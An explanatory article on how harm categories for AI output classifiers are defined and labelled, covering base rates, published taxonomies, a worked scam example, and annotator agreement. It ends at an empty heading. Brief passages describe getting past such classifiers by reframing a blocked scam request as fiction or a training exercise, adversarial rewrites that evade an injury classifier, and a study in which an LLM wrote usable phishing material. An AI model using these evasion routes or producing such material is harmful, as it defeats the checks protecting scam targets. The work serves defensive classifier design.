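# Defining harmful AI outputs for classifiers with contrasting examples

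## What an output classifier does and why it needs a definition of harm

An output classifier is a model that scores how likely an AI system's text is to belong to a harm category, a class of outputs that a policy forbids or restricts. Companies that offer chatbots and other products built on large language models (LLMs) place these classifiers between the LLM and the user. When an output scores high, the company can block it, log it, or send it to a person for review. Output classifiers are also called guard models, guardrails or moderation models in the literature.

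OpenAI's documentation describes a free moderation service. A developer sends in a text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories (such as hate, self-harm and violence), a yes or no for each category, and one overall flag. Each score measures the model's confidence that the text belongs to the category, not how much damage the text could do.

Someone then has to decide what to do with the score. Usually they set a threshold, say 0.8, and the application treats any text that scores above it as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also stops more harmless ones. OpenAI tells developers to use its scores as signals for their own policy rather than to block text automatically, and warns that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing that was requested. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so a threshold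 that works today may need recalibrating later.

### Counting the mistakes

A classifier with a threshold can flag a harmless text or miss a harmful one, and how much each mistake matters depends heavily on how rare harm is. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on choosing thresholds, has a convenient example. A security team processes 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing, that is, messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. The team's filter catches 90% of the phishing and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate mail. One day then looks like this:

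| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Legitimate | 495 | 49,005 | 49,500 |
| Total | 945 | 49,055 | 50,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all texts that belong to the category, here 500 of 50,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter catches (450 of 500, or 90%), and the false-negative rate is the share it misses, 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags (495 of 49,500, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful (450 of 945, or about 48%). More than half of the flags are therefore false, even though the filter flags only one legitimate email in a hundred. If the true false-positive rate is 1.5%, the number of false flags rises from roughly 500 to roughly 750 a day, yet the difference in rates would be easy to miss on a test set with equal numbers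 of harmful and harmless texts.

With prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, the general relation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, as is normal, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes how OpenAI built an earlier moderation model, reports that only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. The rates for outputs may well differ. With $\pi$ at 0.04% and the same filter as before, precision falls to about 3.5%, or 18 correct flags among some 518. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, since a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.96% of the time.

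The share of items a classifier flags also isn't a direct measure of prevalence. The filter in the table flags 1.9% of the mail, nearly double the true share of phishing. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM labels sampled content to estimate how much of it breaks a policy. Its designers tune the LLM's instructions for a low false-positive rate, because false positives cause most of the error when violations are rare.

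### Prompts and outputs

A prompt classifier checks the user's request before the LLM responds, while an output classifier checks what the LLM wrote, so the two can classify the same exchange differently. If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password, one LLM may decline and suggest ways to recover the user's own password, and another may start listing steps. A prompt classifier has to treat both exchanges alike because the request is the same.

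In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often a prompt's harmfulness label matches the label of the response. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight LLMs. Another LLM judged whether each of the 41,944 responses complied with a malicious intent, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels against those of two people. Only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, and the prompt and response labels agreed for 50.46% of the pairs, barely better than chance.

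A good part of the disagreement in that last figure comes from comparing two definitions of "malicious". Only about one in six of the prompts marked malicious is an outright harmful instruction, and the others are prompt injections (texts that try to override a system's own instructions). A second result from the same corpus is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the prompt labels. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one LLM, only 18 did so from all seven. Whether a prompt draws a harmful response therefore depends on which LLM answers, at least among the fairly small ones tested (2 to 27 billion parameters).

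A model that can recognise a harmful request may still fulfil it. In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) used five open LLMs to sort 70,015 prompts into phishing requests and legitimate ones. One of them, Phi-3 14B, missed under 1% of the phishing requests. When asked to carry out a sample of such requests, it produced directly usable phishing material for 82% to 91.5% of them, depending on the channel (web page, email, text message or phone script).

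Many published guard models check user inputs, model outputs, or both. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists the Llama Guard series, ShieldGemma, AEGIS, WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard as models typically trained to classify inputs or outputs under a fixed set of categories. *GLiGuard* (2026) treats prompt harmfulness and response harmfulness as separate tasks with separate benchmarks. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, distinguishes output classifiers that judge the complete response from those that score it token by token as the LLM generates it.

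Developers often give an output classifier the prompt as well as the response, because an answer like "yes, twice a day" is hard to judge without the question. But when *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, compared response classification with and without the prompt, a harmful prompt made classifiers more likely to flag the response whether or not it was safe. The prompt had become a shortcut, a feature that often accompanies the harmful label but doesn't make the text harmful.

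### Where the definition comes from

To fill in any cell of the phishing table, someone must first decide which of the 50,000 emails are phishing. A mail server can look up the sender's address or count the links in a message, but there is no similar way to look up whether something is harmful.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, give the clearest demonstration that a harm label depends on the policy as well as the content, though they used images rather than text. They assembled 62 pairs of images, each an unsafe picture and an edited copy without the offending detail, and had people label them all under five written policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. The researchers made the extreme policies odd on purpose (the strictest forbids any image of a kiss), so the range surely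 exaggerates how far real platforms differ. But the images were the same under every policy, so even one changed label would be enough to show that the policy matters. The same applies to text. Markov and colleagues note that "I will kill you" counts as violence in their scheme but may be unobjectionable in fiction, and that there is no widely agreed categorisation of undesired content.

The definition therefore has to come from outside the classifier. Part of it is a written rule, which always leaves some cases unsettled. Another part is a set of labelled examples, with positive examples that belong to the category and negative examples that don't. Together, the negatives form the category's contrast class. The rest comes from the procedure that produced the labels, which is the part outsiders see least. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) mentions a repeating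 loop of de-identified real-world data, expert annotation and synthetic text for the company's current moderation model. At each step, somebody decides what the annotators read and what they should do when in doubt.

Under the labelling instructions in *GuardPhish*, the labeller must mark a prompt as phishing whenever its intent is uncertain, so a single rule decides every doubtful case. Markov and colleagues found that when instructions are vague, annotators fall back on their own judgment and the inconsistent labels confuse the model. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) attributes some disagreements to differences in values, and others to ambiguous policy or mistakes in carrying out the task.

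A classifier's error rate depends on whose labels it is measured against. On *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, Llama Guard 3 misses 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma misses 50.2%. The benchmark's analysis links high miss rates in guards of this kind to harms outside their documented coverage. We therefore can't tell from the miss rate alone whether a guard is a poor classifier or a decent classifier of a narrower category.

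Even a perfect score against the labels would not show that a classifier keeps outputs safe. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) formally models a policy as a given set of forbidden outputs, and acknowledges that guaranteed compliance would not guarantee safety, since the policy can fail to capture what safety requires.

### Four outputs and the category "help with scams"

Suppose a company wants its classifier to catch help with scams. It could start from a rule like the one in Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which prohibits customers from using AI agents to "generate content that leads to phishing, social engineering, or fraud". It could also start from an existing category. OpenAI's moderation service has no category for scams, and the nearest is "illicit", which covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts. A finished scam message doesn't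 clearly fit that category, because it is a tool for carrying out the scam and contains no advice or instruction.

Now consider four outputs that the company's LLM might write:

- a ready-to-send message that impersonates a bank and asks the recipient to confirm a password through a link;
- a leaflet that teaches pensioners to spot such messages, with the typical phrases quoted;
- a scene from a novel in which a con artist talks a widow out of her savings over the phone;
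- a message in a scammer's style that an employer will send to its own staff, to see who clicks.

The bank message belongs in the category on any sensible reading, and the leaflet doesn't. The leaflet is still a hard case for a machine, since it shares its topic and much of its vocabulary with the real thing. The name for such a text is a boundary negative. The five LLMs that labelled *GuardPhish* wrongly called between about 5% and 26% of the legitimate prompts phishing, and the main culprits were prompts written for defence or education, for instance a request to describe how to recognise look-alike domains that mimic Amazon. (Those were prompts. An output classifier faces the same overlap in the leaflet itself.)

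The novel is less clear. Most people would want an LLM to be able to write crime fiction, and Markov and colleagues' remark about threats in fiction supports this. But if the scene contains the con artist's complete phone script, good enough to use in a real scam, it is unclear whether the fictional frame should still count. Someone could reasonably say that it depends on how much usable script there is, but they would then have to specify how much is acceptable.

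The staff-training message is harder still, because it may match a real scam word for word. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first draft of the company's rules for model behaviour, discusses a similar case in which a security company may want phishing emails as synthetic data to train protective classifiers, though the same capability does harm in a scammer's hands. The GuardPhish instructions, by contrast, count "simulating" malicious activity as phishing, so they would presumably include the exercise. If the exercise and the scam are identical, no classifier that reads only the text can tell them apart. The company can forbid both, allow both, or give the classifier more information, such as who is asking and why.

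The company's training examples will determine whether the classifier treats the leaflet and the novel as scams, even if nobody at the company ever decides the question. If the positives are a thousand fake bank messages and the negatives are a thousand harmless texts drawn at random from chatbot traffic, such as recipes, homework and code, a classifier can separate the two sets by checking whether a text mentions a bank account and urges haste. That check would label the leaflet a scam, and quite possibly the novel too. If the company replaces the random negatives with leaflets, genuine bank notices and crime fiction, the check no longer separates the two sets, and the classifier has to learn some other feature, perhaps whether the text addresses a target and asks for something. It then learns a different category, even though the positives and the written rule haven't changed.

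Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that generates its training data from a written list of allowed and disallowed content, such as recipes for mustard (allowed) and mustard gas (disallowed). To keep the classifiers from flagging harmless material, Anthropic also trained them on a fixed set of benign queries from a contractor. The refusal rate then rose by only 0.38% on a sample of real traffic, though the announcement doesn't show how much the benign queries helped keep the increase small.

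The bank-message example rests on a general claim that negative examples define a harm category as much as positive ones do. This could be false. A capable LLM has already learned a lot about scams, so a clear written rule may be enough, and the choice of negatives would then hardly matter. The evidence so far doesn't favour relying on the rule alone. When Zhang and colleagues gave complete policies to current LLMs, the best one, GPT-5.5, named the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of the easiest cases. However, each policy had about twenty rules, so an exact match is much harder than a single yes-or-no judgement about scams. A direct test would hold the rule and the positives fixed, change only the negatives, and check whether the verdicts on the novel and the staff exercise change.

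## Written harm categories and the cases they leave open

A written harm category often begins as one sentence and grows as people find texts they can't classify with it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a harassment category from work at Cisco that runs to over 300 lines. Published categories are usually far shorter, but a short definition leaves most of the same questions to whoever applies it, so the long version is a useful guide to what a definition has to contain.

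### The parts of a written category

The core definition states what a category covers. For Cisco's harassment category, this is content that enables or promotes the harassment, intimidation or targeted abuse of a real person or group. Labellers check the text for the required elements, which are a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. If any of these is missing, they should not flag the text as harassment. A request for a convincing bomb threat has no identifiable target, so it has to fall under another category.

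Exclusions list texts that resemble those in a harm category but fall outside it. Banko, MacKeen and Ray (2020), in *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, define "identity attack" as severe abuse of people for belonging to a protected or vulnerable group. They exclude attacks on institutions, the use of slurs by the group the slurs target, education about hate speech, and reports of what someone else said. They also advise against basing definitions on adjectives such as "hateful" or "toxic", because annotators will interpret them differently.

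Severity levels let a platform treat the worst cases differently from the mild ones. Banko and colleagues classify abuse as severe if, for example, it expresses direct intent, threatens immediate harm or breaks the law.

Finally, the policy needs a rule for texts that fit two categories. Banko and colleagues let categories overlap. A call to shoot someone that uses a racial slur is both an identity attack and a threat of violence, while a threat to shoot up a school is only a threat of violence. Markov and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's categories as mutually exclusive as possible, to reduce ambiguity for annotators. Exclusive categories are also simpler to report on, but the fake bank message is both a fraud and an attempt to get private data, and putting it in one category leaves it out of the count for the other.

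OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy is worth setting out in full because it put permitted subcategories next to the forbidden ones.

| Category | Forbidden | Expressly permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | S3: involves minors; S2: acts that could be illegal in real life; S1: other erotic content | S0: non-erotic or contextualised, such as medical or sex-education material |
| Hateful | H2: threats or calls for violence; H1: derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral mentions of a group; H0.b: hate speech quoted in order to comment on it |
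| Violence | V2: extremely graphic violence; V1: threats or support for violence | V0: neutral depictions of violence in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions or support | None listed |
| Harassment | Content that may torment or annoy people, or make harassment more likely | None listed |

The right-hand column describes boundary negatives in words. A leaflet that quotes scam messages to warn pensioners is the fraud equivalent of H0.b, so a scam category in this style would list such leaflets at level zero. The classifier predicted only eight labels, the five categories plus S3, H2 and V2, so the permitted levels guided the people who labelled the data but never appeared in the output.

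The published definitions for OpenAI's current moderation service are short. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes the hate definition, which covers content that expresses, incites or promotes hate on grounds such as race or religion. The fuller wording in Berlin and Swanda's appendix adds that hateful content about an unprotected group, such as chess players, is harassment, but it has no counterpart to H0.b. OpenAI may well keep longer instructions for its annotators. It has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that takes a written policy as input each time it classifies something, so a customer can write the permitted cases into that policy.

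### Categories in a sentence or two

Other developers' published lists of categories are about as short. *Llama Guard* (2023), from Meta, introduced a model that applies one adjustable taxonomy to both prompts and responses. The model's successor, Llama Guard 3, has 14 categories based on a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking association. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents MLCommons' own benchmark, which uses 12. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, extended the company's earlier Aegis taxonomy to 12 core categories and 9 finer ones. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists eight categories for outputs and a ninth, used only for inputs, that covers attempts to override a model's instructions.

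The categories have similar names, but their definitions use different verbs, and the difference matters a lot for scams. The last column of the table applies each definition to the ready-to-send bank message.

| Taxonomy | Nearest category | What the output must do | Bank message |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Illicit | Give advice or instruction on committing illicit acts | Unclear |
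| Llama Guard 3 | Non-violent crimes | Enable, encourage or endorse crimes, including fraud and scams | Belongs |
| AILuminate | Nonviolent crimes | The same, though it may describe such crimes or contain information about them | Belongs |
| Aegis (original version) | Criminal planning | Help people plan or engage in crimes, including financial ones, or contain a confession | Belongs |
| Qwen3Guard | Non-violent illegal acts | Give guidance or advice for illegal activities (fraud isn't named) | Unclear |

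Of the five, only AILuminate explicitly permits content like the leaflet. The Aegis definition includes confessions to crimes and has no exception for fiction, so it oddly covers a con artist in the novel who boasts about past frauds. Qwen3Guard would probably catch the bank message anyway under "unethical acts", a category for any immoral content. Banko and colleagues warn about adjectives of this kind, and a strict labeller could use "unethical" to flag the novel as well.

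Some developers add a label for doubtful cases. Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, unsafe and "controversial", which means that their harmfulness depends on context or that applications may disagree about it. A customer can run it in strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe. Each mode did better on a different dataset, so no single yes-or-no boundary would have suited both. On prompts from the original Aegis dataset, the 4-billion-parameter model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 90.9 in strict mode and 75.3 in loose mode. On prompts from OpenAI's more permissive dataset, it scored 67.9 in strict mode and 80.2 in loose mode.

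However, the Qwen team identified controversial texts by comparing models' labels, not by asking people which texts were contestable. They split the training data in two and trained a pair of models on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one model leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't seen, and the team marked any text that received conflicting labels as controversial. This method finds texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe in one developer's data. It could easily miss a text that one community considers safe and another considers unsafe if similar texts are labelled consistently in the training data.

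AEGIS2.0 gave its annotators a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous texts, which records that the annotator was unsure. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating combined images and text, has experts mark a case as underdetermined when the verdict depends on an audience or purpose that the case doesn't specify. For the fake scam message that an employer sends to its staff, "underdetermined" seems the most useful of these labels, because the company can see from it what information is missing.

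### Four meanings of "harmful output"

People use "harmful output" to mean at least four things: a text on a harmful subject, a text requested with harmful intent, a text with harmful content, and a text likely to lead to harm in the world. The scam outputs differ in which of these meanings they fit, as follows.

| Output | Harmful subject | Harmful intent of the user | Harmful content | Likely harm |
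|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank message | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, if someone sends it |
| Leaflet for pensioners | Yes | No | No | No, and it may prevent some |
| Scene in a novel | Yes | Probably not | Depends on how usable the phone script is | Little, unless a reader copies the script |
| Staff exercise | Yes | No, if the request is genuine | Yes | Little, if it stays with the employer |

Subject is the easiest of the four to detect but the least useful for telling the outputs apart, since all four are about scams. Some policies still use it. Qwen3Guard's input policy is meant to flag queries that raise potentially harmful topics, while its output policy covers content that gives harmful information or advice. Qwen3Guard could therefore flag a question about how scams work even when the answer is harmless.

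Everyone presumably cares most about likely harm, but a classifier can't observe it. A message that impersonates a bank and asks for a password does nothing in a drafts folder but a great deal of damage when it reaches ten thousand inboxes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a formal result that harm is undecidable once a system is expressive enough, meaning that no procedure that checks the system's actions as it runs can tell in every case which of them will be harmful. That result concerns consequences, so a classifier can still check whether a message impersonates a bank and asks for a password. In practice, policy writers therefore describe content and hope that it tracks harm well enough.

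### Why intent and content need separate labels

Berlin and Swanda label intent and content independently in every category. Intent means an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and content means harmful material in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, the conversation shows intent but contains no harmful material. If a user innocently asks for a summary of a public forum thread that turns out to coordinate abuse of a real person, the conversation may contain harmful material even though the user meant no harm.

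A consumer chatbot may only need to block the content, since asking isn't itself a violation. A company's security team may want a record of the intent, even if the model refused every time, in order to spot repeat abusers. One combined label can't serve both of them. It also can't distinguish the bank message from the staff exercise, whereas separate labels can, provided that the conversation reveals the employer's purpose. (A scammer can claim to be an employer, of course. Separate labels record the claim's effect on the verdict but don't verify it.)

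AEGIS2.0's annotators gave each dialogue a single label covering both the prompt and the response. A response classifier needs labels for the response itself, and a dialogue may be labeled "unsafe" only because of the user's request, even if the model refused it. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues therefore had three LLMs relabel the responses in all the dialogues that people had marked unsafe. Training on these labels instead of the dialogue labels substantially improved the detection of harmful responses.

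A related problem is how much text to judge at once. If the classifier judges each sentence separately, it will flag the leaflet, because some of its sentences are quotations from real scams. Judging the whole reply fixes that, but a user could ask for a polite notice in a bank's style, then for a line warning that the account will close, then for an invitation to confirm details through a link. Each reply would be harmless by itself, but together they make the bank message. AILuminate judges a single prompt and response, and Ghosh, Luger and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out hazards that emerge over a longer dialogue.

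Berlin and Swanda apply both labels to the full conversation for this reason. But a label on the conversation doesn't identify which reply to block, and one bad exchange causes everything around it to be labeled too. Qwen3Guard's generative version receives the dialogue as context and classifies only the latest query or response. This seems better for a classifier that has to decide about one output at a time, though it will still miss a scam that someone assembles across separate conversations.

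### Can a finite rule settle every case?

According to an old philosophical argument, a company can never resolve all these difficulties by writing more rules. Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in the 1940s for the possibility that even a carefully defined word will be unclear in a case nobody foresaw. He distinguished it from ordinary vagueness, which a more precise rule can fix. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. As *Metis AI* (2026) recounts, Hart described a legal concept as having a core of settled meaning with a "penumbra of doubt" around it.

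Applied to harm categories, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A written category is finite and uses general terms, such as "enable" or "real target".
2. General terms have clear cases and doubtful ones.
3. People can always produce texts that the author of the rule didn't foresee.
4. A further rule can settle a doubtful case, but it too uses general terms, so it has doubtful cases of its own.
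5. Therefore, whatever finite rule we write, some possible text will remain unsettled.

Premises 1 to 3 seem right. Cisco's long hate-speech document covers the glorification of hate but has no ruling on genocide denial, and the gap came to light when a benchmark included a request for an article minimising the Armenian genocide. Premise 4 is too strong. "Flag every output" and "flag any output that contains the word 'password'" are finite rules that settle every case, though they settle many of them wrongly. The argument needs the weaker claim that no finite rule settles every case *correctly*, and this requires a standard of correctness independent of the rule.

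Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, tries to prove a claim of this sort with information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct label of a text and $W$ the information in the written specification. (Young uses other letters.) The entropy $H(Y)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about the label before consulting the specification. The mutual information $I(Y;W)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that if harm is defined externally to the specification, then

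$$I(Y;W) < H(Y).$$

The two sides differ by $H(Y \mid W)$, the uncertainty that remains once we know the specification, so the theorem means that some uncertainty always remains. The proof starts from the fact that $Y$ is external to the specification and therefore contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would determine $Y$ completely, which contradicts this.

The first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to show. Suppose a company's policy team decides that the bank message and the staff exercise are harmful and that the leaflet and the novel aren't, and someone writes those four verdicts down as the rule. If we pick one of the four texts at random, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, and the rule removes all of that uncertainty. The labels came from outside the rule, yet the rule contains all the information in them. For the theorem to hold, "external" must therefore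 mean "containing information that isn't in the rule", rather than just "decided elsewhere", and then the conclusion follows by definition.

Young also argues from semantic entropy, the paper's measure of how much people's interpretations of a word vary. If 90% of people think "help with scams" includes staff exercises and 10% think it doesn't, the semantic entropy is about 0.47 bits. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with the truth about harm when this number is above zero. But Young infers from the existence of uncertainty that the specification can't remove all of it, and the four-text example shows that this doesn't follow. A company can also choose one interpretation for its own policy. Young could fairly object that the company's choice doesn't determine what is really harmful, but then I(Y;W) would measure the rule against a moral truth, while an output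 classifier only has to apply a policy.

So the information theory adds little to Hart and Waismann. A finite rule will very plausibly go wrong somewhere in an unlimited space of possible texts, but the support for this comes from experience with language and rules, not from the theorem.

### Settling only the cases that occur

A classifier only processes a company's traffic, so if a written rule settles nearly all of that traffic, the unusual cases left over arguably matter little. Contracts also leave cases open. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes a complete contract as one that secures the desired behaviour in every state of the world, and draws on economic literature about why real contracts fall short. People still sign incomplete contracts because outside institutions help fill the gaps. A policy team can similarly fill gaps in a harm category by issuing new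 rulings.

Cisco's experience mostly supports this reply. After Cisco replaced one-paragraph definitions with the long documents, the leading LLMs disagreed on only a few conversations per thousand. But harm is rare, so even a few disagreements can be a lot relative to the number of harmful conversations. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave different content labels for harassment in about 1.5 of every 1,000 conversations, and Cisco's estimated base rate for harassment is only about 9 in 1,000. That is roughly one dispute for every six conversations in the category. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the remaining disagreements by hand and judged most of them genuinely ambiguous. Typically the LLMs relied on different provisions of the same document, such as a rule about the presence of slurs and an exclusion for educational use. LLMs can also agree on a wrong label when the rule itself is wrong.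 The first version of Cisco's harassment category excluded political criticism of public figures, and it missed 17 requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians.

The reply has a bigger weakness when the users are adversaries, because they change their requests to get around the rule. A scammer whose bank message is blocked will next ask for it as part of a novel, and then as a staff training exercise. A rule that settled 99.9% of last month's traffic may settle much less of next month's. New rulings can narrow the gap, but only after somebody notices the new cases.

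A clearer rule also can't supply facts that are absent from the text. One example is reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Banko and colleagues' written rule excludes in-group use. Chance and Chang tested eight LLMs and moderation systems on 300 posts that community members had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory, and no system agreed reliably with those labels. In systems that accept a policy in the prompt, adding explicit definitions changed the justifications more than the decisions. Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, because Chance and Chang counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, although it could have flagged the post for another reason. Still, a rule about in-group use is hard to apply if the post doesn't show who wrote it. The staff exercise has the same problem,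 because the text doesn't show the employer's purpose.

A company can settle such cases with a default. The labelling instructions in *GuardPhish* treat any uncertain prompt as phishing, while Cisco's harassment category tells labellers to flag only when every required element is unambiguously present. If nobody knows who asked for the staff exercise, labellers would flag the message under the GuardPhish default, but not under a scam category built like Cisco's with intent as a required element. A default settles every leftover case but leads to a predictable kind of error. Labellers also still have to decide what counts as "uncertain" or "unambiguous", which gives premise 4 some support after all. Berlin and Swanda found that two LLMs given the same instruction about how cautiously to flag still resolved the same edge case differently.

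## Annotation guidelines and how far labellers agree

Annotation guidelines are written instructions that people or models follow when they assign labels. Once a company has defined its scam category, labellers apply the definition to thousands of texts, and the classifier learns from their labels. If the labellers interpret the guidelines differently, the classifier learns a mix of their interpretations that nobody chose. Companies therefore measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent labellers give the same text the same label.

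### From instructions to labels

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, documented this process in unusual detail for a very simple category. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues built a system that continued short pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and trained an output classifier to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. They chose injury arbitrarily, as a stand-in for a catastrophe that an AI system must never cause. The classifier was tiny by today's standards, so its performance is mostly of historical interest, but labellers still face the same difficulties.

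Even "injury" needed a careful definition. Labellers had to answer yes if the new sentence, read in the most natural way, introduced an injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the story had suggested. The injury had to have begun by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted. This threshold is arbitrary, but labellers can compare a slap or a stubbed toe with it. If the definition had required a "serious" injury, each labeller would have had to choose their own threshold.

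New labellers first had to correctly label ten test texts that Redwood's staff had already labelled. Staff also audited a sample of the labellers' later work. More than 100 people took part, but 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels, so the data mostly reflects how a fairly small group understood the rule.

Most training texts (89%) got a single label. When several people had labelled a training text and disagreed, a staff member's label took precedence. If no staff member had labelled it, the most common label was used, and ties were resolved in favour of the more injurious answer. For the test set, two people labelled every text and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements (adjudication). This seems a sensible way to divide the effort, because one wrong label among 166,000 training texts hardly affects the classifier, but a wrong label in the test set can make a correct prediction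 look like an error or hide a real one.

Labellers could also answer "Unsure". Ziegler and colleagues treated these texts as injurious in training because they wanted a cautious classifier. The category it learned was therefore closer to "injurious or possibly injurious", although the written definition hadn't changed. The test set had no "Unsure" option because of a miscommunication with the labelling vendor, so labellers marked many borderline texts as injurious.

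A guideline also changes while people use it. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues held regular calibration sessions to review ambiguous texts and cases where outside annotators and in-house auditors had disagreed. They rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples. If half the labellers flagged a fake scam message that an employer sends to its own staff, a calibration session would produce a ruling on such messages and add it to the guideline. Earlier labels may still follow the old reading unless someone corrects them.

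Some teams give part of the work to an LLM. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs for 19 kinds of harm. In their experience, people's labels stayed inconsistent even after extensive training. So GPT-4 labelled each pair first, and the annotators saw its label and reasons before they decided. GPT-4 then inspected 20% of each finished batch, and annotators redid any batch in which fewer than 80% of the inspected labels passed. Human inspectors sampled 10% of what remained, and 85% of those labels had to pass.

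Ji and colleagues report that labels became more consistent, but this is to be expected because all the annotators had read the same suggestion. The first inspection is also weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 was checking labels that its own suggestions had influenced. The human inspection is better evidence, but a batch could pass it with 15% of the sampled labels wrong.

### Agreement beyond chance

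The two labellers disagreed about 391 of Redwood's 100,033 ordinary test texts, an agreement rate of 99.6%. A high rate is easy to reach on these texts because only 2.4% were injurious, so someone who answered "no" every time would agree with the final labels about 97.6% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement we would expect by chance if each labeller kept the same overall share of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. Then

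$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the Redwood labels, suppose that both labellers answered yes for 2.4% of the texts. They would both say yes by chance in $0.024^2$ of cases and both say no in $0.976^2$, so $p_e$ is about 0.953. This gives

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.9961 - 0.9532}{1 - 0.9532} \approx 0.92.$$

The result is approximate because 2.4% is the share after adjudication, not each labeller's own rate. For the labeller who always says no, chance agreement is $0.024 \times 0 + 0.976 \times 1 = 0.976$, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

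When harm is this rare, a kappa of 0.92 means that if one labeller marks a text as injurious, the other does so about 92% of the time. That is good, but the labellers still disagree on roughly one in twelve of the texts that a given labeller flags, which is easy to miss if only the "99.6% agreement" is reported.

Kappa depends on prevalence. If injuries had made up 0.4% of the texts and the labellers had still disagreed on 0.391% of them, kappa would have been about 0.51. A low kappa may therefore reflect rare harm rather than a poor guideline, and kappas from datasets with different shares of harmful texts aren't directly comparable.

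Agreement also depends heavily on which texts people label. Ziegler and colleagues hired contractors to rewrite injurious sentences until the classifier no longer flagged them. In one rewrite, a character points out that the narrator has only one hand, and the reader has to infer that the narrator lost the other, probably recently. Labellers disagreed 10.2% of the time on texts like these, 26 times as often as on ordinary ones, even though the definition was the same.

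The disagreement rate for the adversarial texts is unclear. There were 351 disagreements, which is 10.2% of about 3,440 texts, but the paper lists only 1,584 adversarial test texts, and 351 is 22% of those. The final labels for that set are 84% injurious. If we use that share for both calculations, kappa is about 0.62 at the 10.2% rate and 0.18 at the 22% rate. Both are far below 0.92, so the general point holds, but the 10.2% figure may be too low.

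Labellers were probably unsure more often than their disagreements show, because the "Unsure" option was missing. Two labellers who are both unsure and both settle for yes count as agreeing. While Redwood was collecting adversarial texts for training, labellers could still choose "Unsure", and they used it for about 30% of the contractors' texts at first and 20% later.

A company that tests its scam guideline on random chatbot traffic should therefore expect very high agreement, because almost all of the sample will be harmless requests, such as those for recipes or homework help. The company would learn little from the score about whether labellers agree on the crime novel or the staff exercise.

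Disagreement also limits how well we can measure a classifier. Each of Redwood's four classifiers missed only two or three of the 2,447 injurious texts in the ordinary test set. When the researchers reread the four texts that at least one classifier had missed, they considered only one clearly injurious. With so few misses, we can't easily tell a better classifier from one that happens to match the labellers' reading of vague sentences.

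### Auditing labels when harm is rare

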